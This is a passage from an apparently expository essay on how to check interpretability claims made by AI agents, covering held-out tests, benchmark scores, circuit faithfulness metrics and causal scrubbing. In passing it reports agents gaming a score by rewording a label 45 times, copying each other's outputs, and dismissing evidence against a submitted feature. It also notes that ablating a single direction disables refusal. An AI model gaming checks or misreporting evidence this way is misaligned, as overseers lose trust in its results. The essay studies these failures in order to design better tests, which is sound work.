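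Both checks work well for numbers, which are hard to guess. Interpretability needs a version for descriptions, in which evaluators ask the agent what each component does before it runs any experiments, and the same judge scores these answers and the final ones. The difference between the two scores would indicate what the experiments added. Haklay and colleagues asked about recall directly but did not calculate this baseline. Evaluators can also use circuits that have no published explanation for the agent to remember, as in the test set of 84 circuits by Khan and colleagues.

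### Scrambling the evidence

Haklay and colleagues instead tested whether Claude was using its experimental results at all. They took the output of each tool, shuffled it, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0, the agent receives the real results. With α at 1, it receives the same numbers attached to the wrong tokens. If Claude were reproducing the indirect-object circuit from memory, its accuracy should hardly depend on α. The experiment used seven values of α, with three repetitions each. Accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and then fell substantially for both the agent and the one-shot baseline.

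The fall shows that recall alone can't account for the scores. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because either recall or competent analysis could produce it. Suppose head 9.9 gives 85% of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, that name still shows about 26%, while a random token may show as much as 60%, so the evidence from a single sentence points to the wrong token. But if the shuffle differs between sentences, the false peak moves while the right name stays at about 26%, so a careful analyst could still find the pattern by comparing ten sentences. At α = 0.9, the right name shows only about 9%, which is much harder to notice.

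The experiment also does not show how much recall helps when the evidence is clean. Claude might remember the answer, check that the results are consistent with it, and abandon it only when they are badly scrambled. That would produce the same curve, but the agent might do much worse on a circuit it had never read about. Not every agent will abandon a remembered answer, either. The one Bai and colleagues studied endorsed the published indirect-object circuit even though its own version scored −4.2%. Haklay and colleagues also ran the noise test on only one task, the one Claude had most clearly memorized.

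### Swapping the weights of two heads

As an alternative to published answers, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's own behavior. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the output. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

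dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero if nothing changes. The researchers ran the swaps for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then used the distances to calculate a *silhouette score* for each way of grouping the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

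| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

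The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure detects something real. The agent's groups usually scored between the two. Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones, but the rank correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and only 0.03 in Pythia-160M.

Results varied a lot between runs. For acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the published one, but the agent's average across runs was −0.02. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to pick the best of several runs. That seems reasonable, provided the record includes all the runs and someone recalculates the chosen run's score on new examples.

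The measure can show that a grouping is poor, but it can't show that an explanation is right, because it doesn't take the descriptions into account. This is a large gap in an acceptance test. If an agent sorted the heads perfectly but exchanged the explanations of two groups, the score would stay the same. A small distance could also mean that neither head matters much, or that backup heads made up for the swap. Haklay and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

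### What independence requires of an agent

Two human teams usually differ in training, code and habits without anyone arranging it, but two agents may be copies of the same model with access to the same folder. Whoever sets up the replication therefore has to deliberately separate the agents in four respects.

The second agent shouldn't see the first one's reasoning or results. In trial runs without this separation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's outputs. Later in the study, the researchers showed the agents five top-rated reports. Afterward, 87% of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents were evidently imitating the reports, so any resulting agreement was weak evidence.

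The second agent needs to know the claim to attack its weak points. A sensible compromise is to ask it first what the component does, without revealing the claim, and then have it test the claim directly. The wording of the request can also affect the result. Bertran and colleagues found that the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical prompt and one that encouraged the agent to look for support.

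The second agent should write its own implementation, including the code that calculates the score. If it reuses the first agent's code, a bug that silently drops most of the examples will affect both results. Shared tools carry a similar risk. Haklay and colleagues' agent and their one-shot baseline used the same tools and the same advice on reading patching results, so a mistake in the tools or the advice could have misled both.

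When replicating a feature label, using new examples may matter even more than using a new model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable the scores of AI-written labels are by changing one part of the process at a time. One score measures how well a model can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. They calculated the share of variation in this score that came from stable differences between features, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability. When a different model wrote the labels, the share was 0.75 for features from one language model and 0.85 for the other. When the same model wrote them from a new random draw of passages, the shares were only 0.18 and 0.07.

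On three of the study's four measures, the ten top-scoring features from different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, so comparing labels would not have revealed the low overlap. The study compared only two label-writing models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, so other pairs might differ more.

Models from different companies may make different analytic choices. When Gao and Xiao gave their task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. On questions with only one obvious measure, the two families got nearly identical answers, which is more reassuring than agreement among copies of Claude.

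Switching to a different model family helps least with famous results, because different companies train their models on much of the same literature. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had both learned about head 9.9. One simple precaution is to renumber the heads within each layer, and move their weights to match, before the agent starts. This doesn't change what the model computes, but the agent can no longer find the answer by recalling "9.9". The agent may still recognize the sentence about Mary and John, so it should also be required to explain how the head behaves on sentences that were not tested in the original paper.

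## Predictions on fresh inputs and held-out causal interventions

A *held-out test* uses inputs or interventions that the agent couldn't see while it was forming its hypothesis. For example, a checker might ask the agent how head 9.9 behaves on sentences that no paper has tested. An explanation written to fit a set of results will usually fit them even if it is wrong, so the checker needs results that the agent didn't use to write it.

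Someone has to choose the test before the agent starts, or the results so far will influence the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, warns that using an intervention's outcome to choose where to intervene biases the test that follows. For example, if an agent picks one of GPT-2's 144 heads because it had the largest effect on 50 sentences, part of that effect is probably luck, and the same 50 sentences can't show how much. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by picking heads with a search and a pilot experiment, then registering each claim with its heads and expected effect before testing it on newly drawn prompts.

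### Predicting activity and predicting effects

In a held-out test, the agent can predict when a feature or head will be active on unseen text. For example, the label "informal French phrasing" implies that the feature will be active on a French chat message but not on a French contract or an English chat message. The agent can also predict how an intervention that it didn't use during discovery will affect the model's output.

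*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also distinguishes between showing that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations and showing how the output changes when someone alters that concept. It warns that researchers may use the first kind of evidence to justify the second kind of claim.

### Scoring labels by predicted activity

Most automated scoring tests a label's predictions but not its causal claims. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested these labels both ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or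 no causal effect.

Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI, has simpler scores. For *detection*, a language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. For *fuzzing*, the model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported inspecting Delphi's labels for 50 features in Gemma-2-2B and judging that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The 38% includes some labels that are true but hard to read. Missing a feature's effect on the output is a more serious error, because a test of the feature's activity alone may never expose it.

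Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could write test prompts, try to break its own hypothesis and steer the model. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% over three scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Human interpretability researchers averaged only 67.6%. (The post's summary says 58%, but that is the humans' score for detection alone, beside the other methods' overall averages.)

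The post treats these results as weak evidence that the features limit how well any label can score. The examples suggest that the scoring is also flawed. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If the feature is active on those phrases, the less complete label got the better score. For another feature, the human label correctly identified that the feature anticipates words related to applications but scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. These scores seem to partly measure how easily another language model can apply a label.

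The agent could also check its score as it worked, so the score was no longer a held-out test. In one investigation, it reworded a label 45 times to gain 2%, without running further experiments. It seldom used steering, which didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

The framework by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (May 2026) has two loops, one for finding features and one for explaining them. In the first, the agent groups prompts by the features they activate and runs statistical tests to find features that are unusually active in one group. In the second, the agent writes prompts to test each label and ranks the competing labels by their average position on seven measures. Steering is optional and doesn't affect the ranking by default.

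That average can hide a failed prediction. One of the revised labels for the French feature had a perfect detection score, even though the feature was on average less active on the prompts that should have triggered it than on the controls. That label still ranked above the original. A held-out test would give the most weight to whether the feature was active on the prompts that should trigger it according to the label.

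Marin-Llobet and Ferrando got more informative results when they used steering. Strengthening a feature labeled as Spanish language and culture changed Gemma-2-2B's continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. The same intervention made the chat version of the model slip into Spanish. These are individual examples, so they show that the effect can happen but not how reliably.

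### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) tested agents at both levels on material they couldn't see. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or cats, and had to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, three of which appeared at both of the layers studied. The agent could write its own texts and measure which features they activated before submitting one feature.

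The evaluators had already frozen 20 test texts for each task. Eight expressed the concept, eight were near misses (such as English sentences about Portuguese) and four were unrelated. They calculated three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

For the rank score, the evaluators ranked every feature in the dictionary by its activity on each text that expressed the concept. The agent's feature has an average rank of r_f, and a reference feature chosen by experts has an average rank of r_exp. A score of 100 means the two features did equally well. AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an activation score of 0.

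In the steering test, Gemma responded to 20 instructions in three conditions: with the submitted feature strengthened, with no change, and with a random direction of the same size added. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. T_f, T_base and T_random are the average ratings in these three conditions, respectively.

| Score | Expert features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
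| Rank | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that pick out a concept, but their features were much worse at making the model express it. The same pattern holds within a single agent, Kimi K3, which scored only 30.26 on steering. By GPT-4o's ratings, Grok 4.6's features raised the concept's presence by about 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

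The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The benchmark's creators had used the same test texts to verify many of the expert features, so 98.92 is not a held-out score. The expert features also kept their preset steering strengths, while the evaluators chose a strength for each of the agents' other features using five trial prompts.

A feature can also classify fresh inputs well but steer poorly. For real estate listings, the expert feature separated the test texts perfectly but scored only 39 on steering. A feature that agents chose more often had a lower AUROC of 0.917 and scored 90 on steering, though 32.5% of the steered text was broken or badly repetitive.

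Tests of activity are still useful for screening. In one set of runs on Portuguese, three agents submitted the same feature, which had no steering effect. The published activations give it an AUROC of about 0.73, so a quick activity test would have raised doubts before anyone tried steering. But passing such a test supports only the feature's label. The claim that the model uses the feature, or that strengthening it will control the output, needs a test at the second level. Failing that test doesn't refute the label, because a feature can track a concept without controlling what the model writes.

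### A protocol for the name-mover claim

A held-out test of head 9.9 could go as follows. The numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

1. Write down the claim and its scope: in sentences of the indirect-object type, head 9.9 attends mainly to the name that isn't repeated, and what it writes directly raises the model's preference for that name.

2. Split the sentences by template as well as at random. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The tester could set aside five whole templates and a random fifth of the sentences from the other ten. The random split tests only new words in familiar sentences. New templates matter because, as Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, GPT-2's circuit for this task depends heavily on the order of the names. Both orders should be in the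 test set, with separate scores.

3. Predict the head's activity. For instance, it will give the right name more attention than any other name in at least 90% of the held-out sentences.

4. Predict the direction and size of the effect of a new intervention. Instead of the sentences with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used, a new test could replace the head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence whose right name is Alice. The agent might predict that Alice will gain on Mary by 0.5 to 1.5 logits, and that John's score will barely change.

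5. Run the same intervention on 20 random heads from nearby layers that aren't part of the claimed circuit, and scale each change to the same size as the one made to head 9.9.

6. Apply a pass rule chosen in advance. The effect might have to go in the right direction in all five new templates, fall within the predicted range on average, and exceed the effect for at least 19 of the 20 control heads.

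The prediction in step 4 has to specify whether later heads may respond to the change. Backup heads take over when the name movers are removed, so an agent that correctly identified the name movers' role could still fail a test that requires the model to stop working. The prediction also shouldn't assume that changing one head will reliably change the answer. He et al. swapped the outputs of sets of heads between pairs of sentences and checked whether GPT-2 small then preferred the other sentence's answer. No single head or pair achieved this more than 90% of the time, but a set of three did. This fits the earlier agent's failure to transfer names by patching head 9.9 alone.

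Step 5 uses other heads as controls because a random direction can be too easy to beat. In 13 of the *SAEScientist-Bench* tasks, the random directions never produced any sign of the concept, so subtracting their results did not change the steering scores.

A correct answer on a new template may still come from a different mechanism. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the published circuit, run alone, did better than the full model on some sentences that repeat both names. The circuit had kept only the path from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, so these heads received no signal that Mary's name was repeated too, as they do in the full model. A tester should therefore check both whether the answer is right and what head 9.9 does on the new sentences.

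### How much evidence is enough to pass

An average success rate just above the threshold isn't enough to accept a claim about a circuit. He et al. simulated the common practice of testing candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any circuit's average success rate clears the threshold. When the best circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

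Their alternative is to keep a running score of the evidence:

E = probability of the results so far if the success rate could be anything / highest probability of those results if the claim is false

The tester accepts the claim when E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, and the chance that E will ever reach 20 for a false claim is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check E after every result and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold. Stopping an ordinary significance test this way would inflate its error rate.

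He and colleagues applied this method, adapted for several candidate circuits, to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They accepted 220 of 223 registered claims that a small number of heads was enough for a task, and every accepted set of heads also passed on a separate sample. The tests took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Near the threshold, the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the circuit's success rate and the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a circuit that succeeds 91% of the time needs about four times as many interventions as one that succeeds 92% of the time.

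They also tested the claim that a model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once a single direction is removed. For each of the five models that refused most such requests before the removal, 120 to 200 trials were enough to accept the claim. On a larger set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. This is strong evidence that removing the direction disables refusal.

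### Who should write the tests

Agents can write good tests. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was strongly active on a sentence about a cat, then discovered that it was even more active on "Copycat killer". The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

But an agent that writes its own tests may choose easy ones or misread the results. On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English passage (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and found that its candidate was highly active on a patient history with no symptoms. It called this activation negligible and submitted the feature anyway.

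Khan and colleagues instructed their agent to include at least one causal intervention in every validation experiment. This is a sensible minimum, since some agents otherwise skip causal tests. However, an agent can satisfy it with an intervention whose result almost any hypothesis would predict correctly.

The agent's own tests should guide discovery, but someone else should write the tests that decide acceptance. A person who writes them before the agent starts won't know what it will claim. For a familiar task, they can still prepare a broad set of sentences and interventions and keep the results sealed. Once the agent has settled on an explanation, it must predict each result. For an unexpected claim, the next best option is for someone to write the tests after reading the claim but before seeing the evidence for it.

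Expert-written tests can have gaps too. The expert feature for Portuguese scored a perfect 100 on the activation test. But when GPT-5.6 Sol tried it on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language, it activated more strongly (33.67) than it had on a Portuguese passage (20.96). The frozen texts included English sentences about Portuguese, but none of them exposed this problem. The feature Sol chose was inactive on that paragraph and scored slightly higher on steering (88.75 against 85), but it scored only 3.97 on rank, which uses the expert feature as the standard. It would make sense to let agents submit counterexamples like this for the next version of the test.

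### Interventions outside the model's normal range

One objection to causal tests is that an intervention may put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, so that its response reveals little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. Strong steering can also visibly break the model's output. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, when agents chose a different feature from the expert's, 21% to 32% of the steered text was broken, depending on the agent.

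A partial answer is to keep interventions within the range of values that the component takes on real inputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this with models that judge whether statements are true or false. They paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value and changed the activation of one or two important neurons by a controlled amount, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

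contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. The researchers fitted the line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, froze it, and only then ran the interventions at ½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the component's range of responses. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a clear response of this kind.

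This is a held-out intervention, but an easy one, since the new values lie between those already measured. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. The response leveled off beyond −1, so a prediction from the line would have failed there. For head 9.9, a tester could ask for predictions at several strengths within the normal range and treat any results outside it as exploratory.

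The type of ablation matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues used average activations instead of zeros because later components may rely on the average, and zeros had given noisy results. But even an activation from a real sentence can be unnatural when combined with activations from a different one. Grant and colleagues propose adding a training objective that keeps altered activations closer to the natural distribution. The protocol's control heads also help, because if equally large changes to them do as much damage, the effect isn't specific to head 9.9.

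### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less reliable each time an agent submits a claim and learns the result. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent submits 20 different false claims and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. If it also receives a detailed score each time, it can adjust its claims to fit the test, as the LessWrong agent did with its 45 rewordings.

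He and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Each trial uses a newly drawn pair of prompts, and evidence about a candidate circuit counts only from the moment the agent proposes it. They also divide the allowed error among the candidates in the order in which the search proposes them. With a total of 5%, for instance, the first candidate might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many the search produces. Later candidates need stronger evidence to pass. (Testing many unrelated claims at once calls for similar corrections.)

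A program can easily produce fresh prompts by filling templates with new names, but new kinds of sentence are harder to produce. Once an agent has had feedback on all 15 templates, none of them can test it on a new kind of sentence, even if every name is new to it. A tester can make the templates last longer by limiting the number of submissions, returning only a pass or a fail, and keeping a few templates for a final test that each agent can take once.

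Publishing a test can also make it less useful. The *SAEScientist-Bench* paper prints all 20 of its Portuguese test texts, so future models may see them in training. Testers who publish their material to be open will need to write new tests for later agents.

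## How much of the model's behavior an explanation must account for

An explanation can pass every held-out test and still cover only a small part of what the model does. For example, every prediction about head 9.9 could be correct while other heads produced most of the behavior. This matters most for whole-circuit findings, which researchers test by running the circuit alone and then running the rest of the model without it.

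### Three scores for a circuit

Let m be a score on the task, such as how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare each result with m(nothing), the score when every component is ablated:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(model without circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

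A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because removing the circuit should remove the whole ability.

A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing unnecessary. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), the condition is that removing any component i must leave the circuit at least a chosen amount δ below the full model:

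m(full model) − m(circuit without i) ≥ δ, for every component i

Here are some invented scores for a circuit of three heads, A, B and C.

| What is running | m |
|---|---|
| Full model | 5.0 |
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 4.6 |
| Everything except A, B and C | 2.2 |
| B and C | 2.2 |
| A and C | 3.0 |
| A and B | 4.6 |

Faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness is (2.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.3, so almost a third of the ability remains without the circuit, perhaps because of backup heads. For minimality, let δ be 0.3. Removing A, B or C leaves the circuit 2.8, 2.0 or 0.4 below the full model, so all three heads pass. But the circuit scores 4.6 with or without C, which passes only because the circuit was already 0.4 below the full model. Measuring the drop from the circuit's own score would be better, since the drop is 2.4 for A, 1.6 for B and 0 for C.

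*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show another weakness of removing components one at a time. One part of the network computes the right answer, and two others send identical signals that cancel out. Removing either of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. Testing every subset would reveal this, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

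A circuit can have high faithfulness but poor completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in a model that writes simple stories. Fourteen had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In the others, the model had other ways to predict the same word.

Researchers also use the word "completeness" differently. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports how much of the ability disappears when the circuit is removed and calls this necessity, so the invented circuit would score 0.7 instead of 0.3. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) equates necessity with completeness but measures the accuracy that remains, so low scores are good again. Wang and colleagues required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same components were removed from both.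 Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" to mean that the total of their neuron scores stays constant from layer to layer. A completeness of 0.1 could describe an excellent circuit or a nearly useless one, so an acceptance standard has to state the formula.

### Whether a fixed threshold makes sense

Some researchers call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* takes this convention from earlier work by Hanna and colleagues. Setting the threshold in advance stops an agent from lowering it after seeing the results. But a small change in the threshold can have a large effect on the conclusion.

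Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training two copies of GPT-2 small, one on ordinary inputs only and the other also on inputs with small disturbances chosen to cause errors (adversarial training). Both remained more than 99% accurate on the indirect-object task. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in each model by importance and measured faithfulness with more and more of them included.

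| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a faithfulness threshold of 70%, the ordinary model seems to have the simpler circuit, but at 90% it needs four times as many connections as the other model. This exaggerates the underlying difference. With 1,000 connections, the two circuits had a faithfulness of 87% and 91%, which happen to fall on either side of the 90% threshold.

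Elimadi argues that an explanation accounting for less than 85% of the model's behavior isn't a circuit, so the comparison at 70% doesn't measure circuit size. This argument depends on accepting the 85% convention. The reversal at 70% is also less well supported than the gap at high thresholds. The gap appeared for all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and again when Elimadi repeated the training on a different collection of text. But the reversal did not appear in that repetition, where the adversarially trained model needed fewer connections at 70% too.

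Adding connections to a circuit can also lower its faithfulness. In the adversarially trained model, the circuit's faithfulness fell from 97% with 2,000 connections to 92% with 4,000. A report should therefore show faithfulness at every size tested, even if the pass mark is a single number.

A faithfulness threshold needs a limit on circuit size, because the whole model always scores 1 and an agent could pass by adding components. It also needs an upper limit, because faithfulness can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit mostly suppress the right answer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead uses the distance from 1, so a circuit scoring 1.3 rates as badly as one scoring 0.7.

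### A circuit for learning from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) shows how much these choices matter in a larger model. It examines how language models pick up a labeling task from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new complaint for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, some heads store each sentence's category at its label. About 90 "readers" then find the labels whose category matches the new sentence, and about two dozen "brakes" suppress the most recent label.

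To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the outputs of all the others. They did this only at the final position, where the model answers, so the test covers how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them. They scored the result by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The table gives the margins for replacement outputs taken from similar prompts.

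| Heads kept | Rare words as labels | Symbols as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 189 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Dividing the remaining margin by the original gives 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols, but the normalized formula gives 51% for rare words and 59% for symbols. The results differ because the model slightly favored one label even when every head was replaced. Keeping about 79 random heads from the same layers did no better than keeping none.

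With 189 heads, the margin was more than twice the full model's. The paper calls this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there no longer does any harm. That is good evidence that no important readers are missing. But the omitted heads evidently affect the answer by holding the margin down in the full model. By Wu and colleagues' measure, the 189 heads match the full model less closely than the 79 do. A rule that only required "at least 90%" would accept the 189 heads without revealing this mismatch.

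Gao and Gao also tested groups of heads on new prompts that hadn't been used to select the heads. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Both effects are large relative to the normal margin of about 0.7 and are unlikely to be a product of selection. However, the new prompts drew on the same pools of sentences, so the test didn't cover new kinds of material.

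The circuit fails the usual test of minimality because removing any single reader causes a loss of at most 0.09. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 must come from at least seven heads. For a mechanism like this, it makes more sense to require each *group* of heads to matter.

### What replaces a removed component

Every score so far depends on what replaces the missing components. Gao and Gao first replaced each missing head's output with its average over ordinary text. The margin fell to about −0.8 whether they kept 67 identified heads, 67 random ones or none, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Replacing a thousand heads this way had given the model's later layers inputs they never normally receive. Gao and Gao solved the problem by using averages over similar prompts instead.

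They then made a subtler mistake, which an agent could easily make too. In one version, they took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacements carried information about the right answer. On symbol labels, the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49, but after the correction they fell short of it by 0.28.

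Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a circuit's score depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% for the indirect-object circuit by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the connections outside the circuit and averaged the scores sentence by sentence, the result was close to 150%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives another example, from a code documentation task. Its circuits were built to work with replacement activations from altered prompts. With average activations instead, two of them scored 0, while one from another model still scored 0.92.

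*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement, since it is not necessarily a neutral value for the model. No replacement is right for every question. If the heads outside the circuit are set to their average output over sentences with other names, that output still carries the information that the answer should be a name. Setting them to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it. The claim should specify whether the circuit is supposed to do this, and the tester should report results for at least two reasonable replacements.

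The choice of replacement matters less in some tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads in the indirect-object task by testing heads after removing the ones they might stand in for. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 to 0.97 with four kinds of replacement, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for removing one head at a time.

Another way to look for omissions is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found almost no backup circuit. Since the second search used the same method as the first, it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

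### When averages hide errors

Suppose a circuit's preference for the right name is twice the model's in half the sentences and zero in the rest. Its average faithfulness is 100%, although it fails to match the model's preference in any sentence.

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation in more detail but can fail for the same reason. The tester writes down what each part of the model is supposed to compute, then replaces that part's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent under the explanation. For example, if head 9.9 only passes on the correct name, its output in a sentence where that name is Mary could be swapped for its output in any other sentence where the correct name is Mary. If the explanation is correct, these swaps shouldn't make the model perform worse.

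*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of a false explanation that passes causal scrubbing. A program is meant to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The proposed explanation, that the program ignores the last number, is false. Causal scrubbing tests it by randomly replacing that number with 1 or −1. In half the cases the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. In the last quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score.

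This kind of cancellation is more likely if the model is already often wrong, because swaps can then improve some answers. Checking each example separately would expose it. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same outputs, such as two ways of sorting a list, unless the explanation specifies the steps.

Faithfulness scores for individual examples also need careful interpretation. Miller and colleagues found some sentences with scores above 10,000%. Wu and colleagues argue that such extremes are mostly harmless because they tend to occur when the full model scores the competing answers almost equally, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. It would be better to report the difference between the circuit's score and the model's for each example.

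A model may use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. A single circuit averaged over both groups might not describe what the model does in either.

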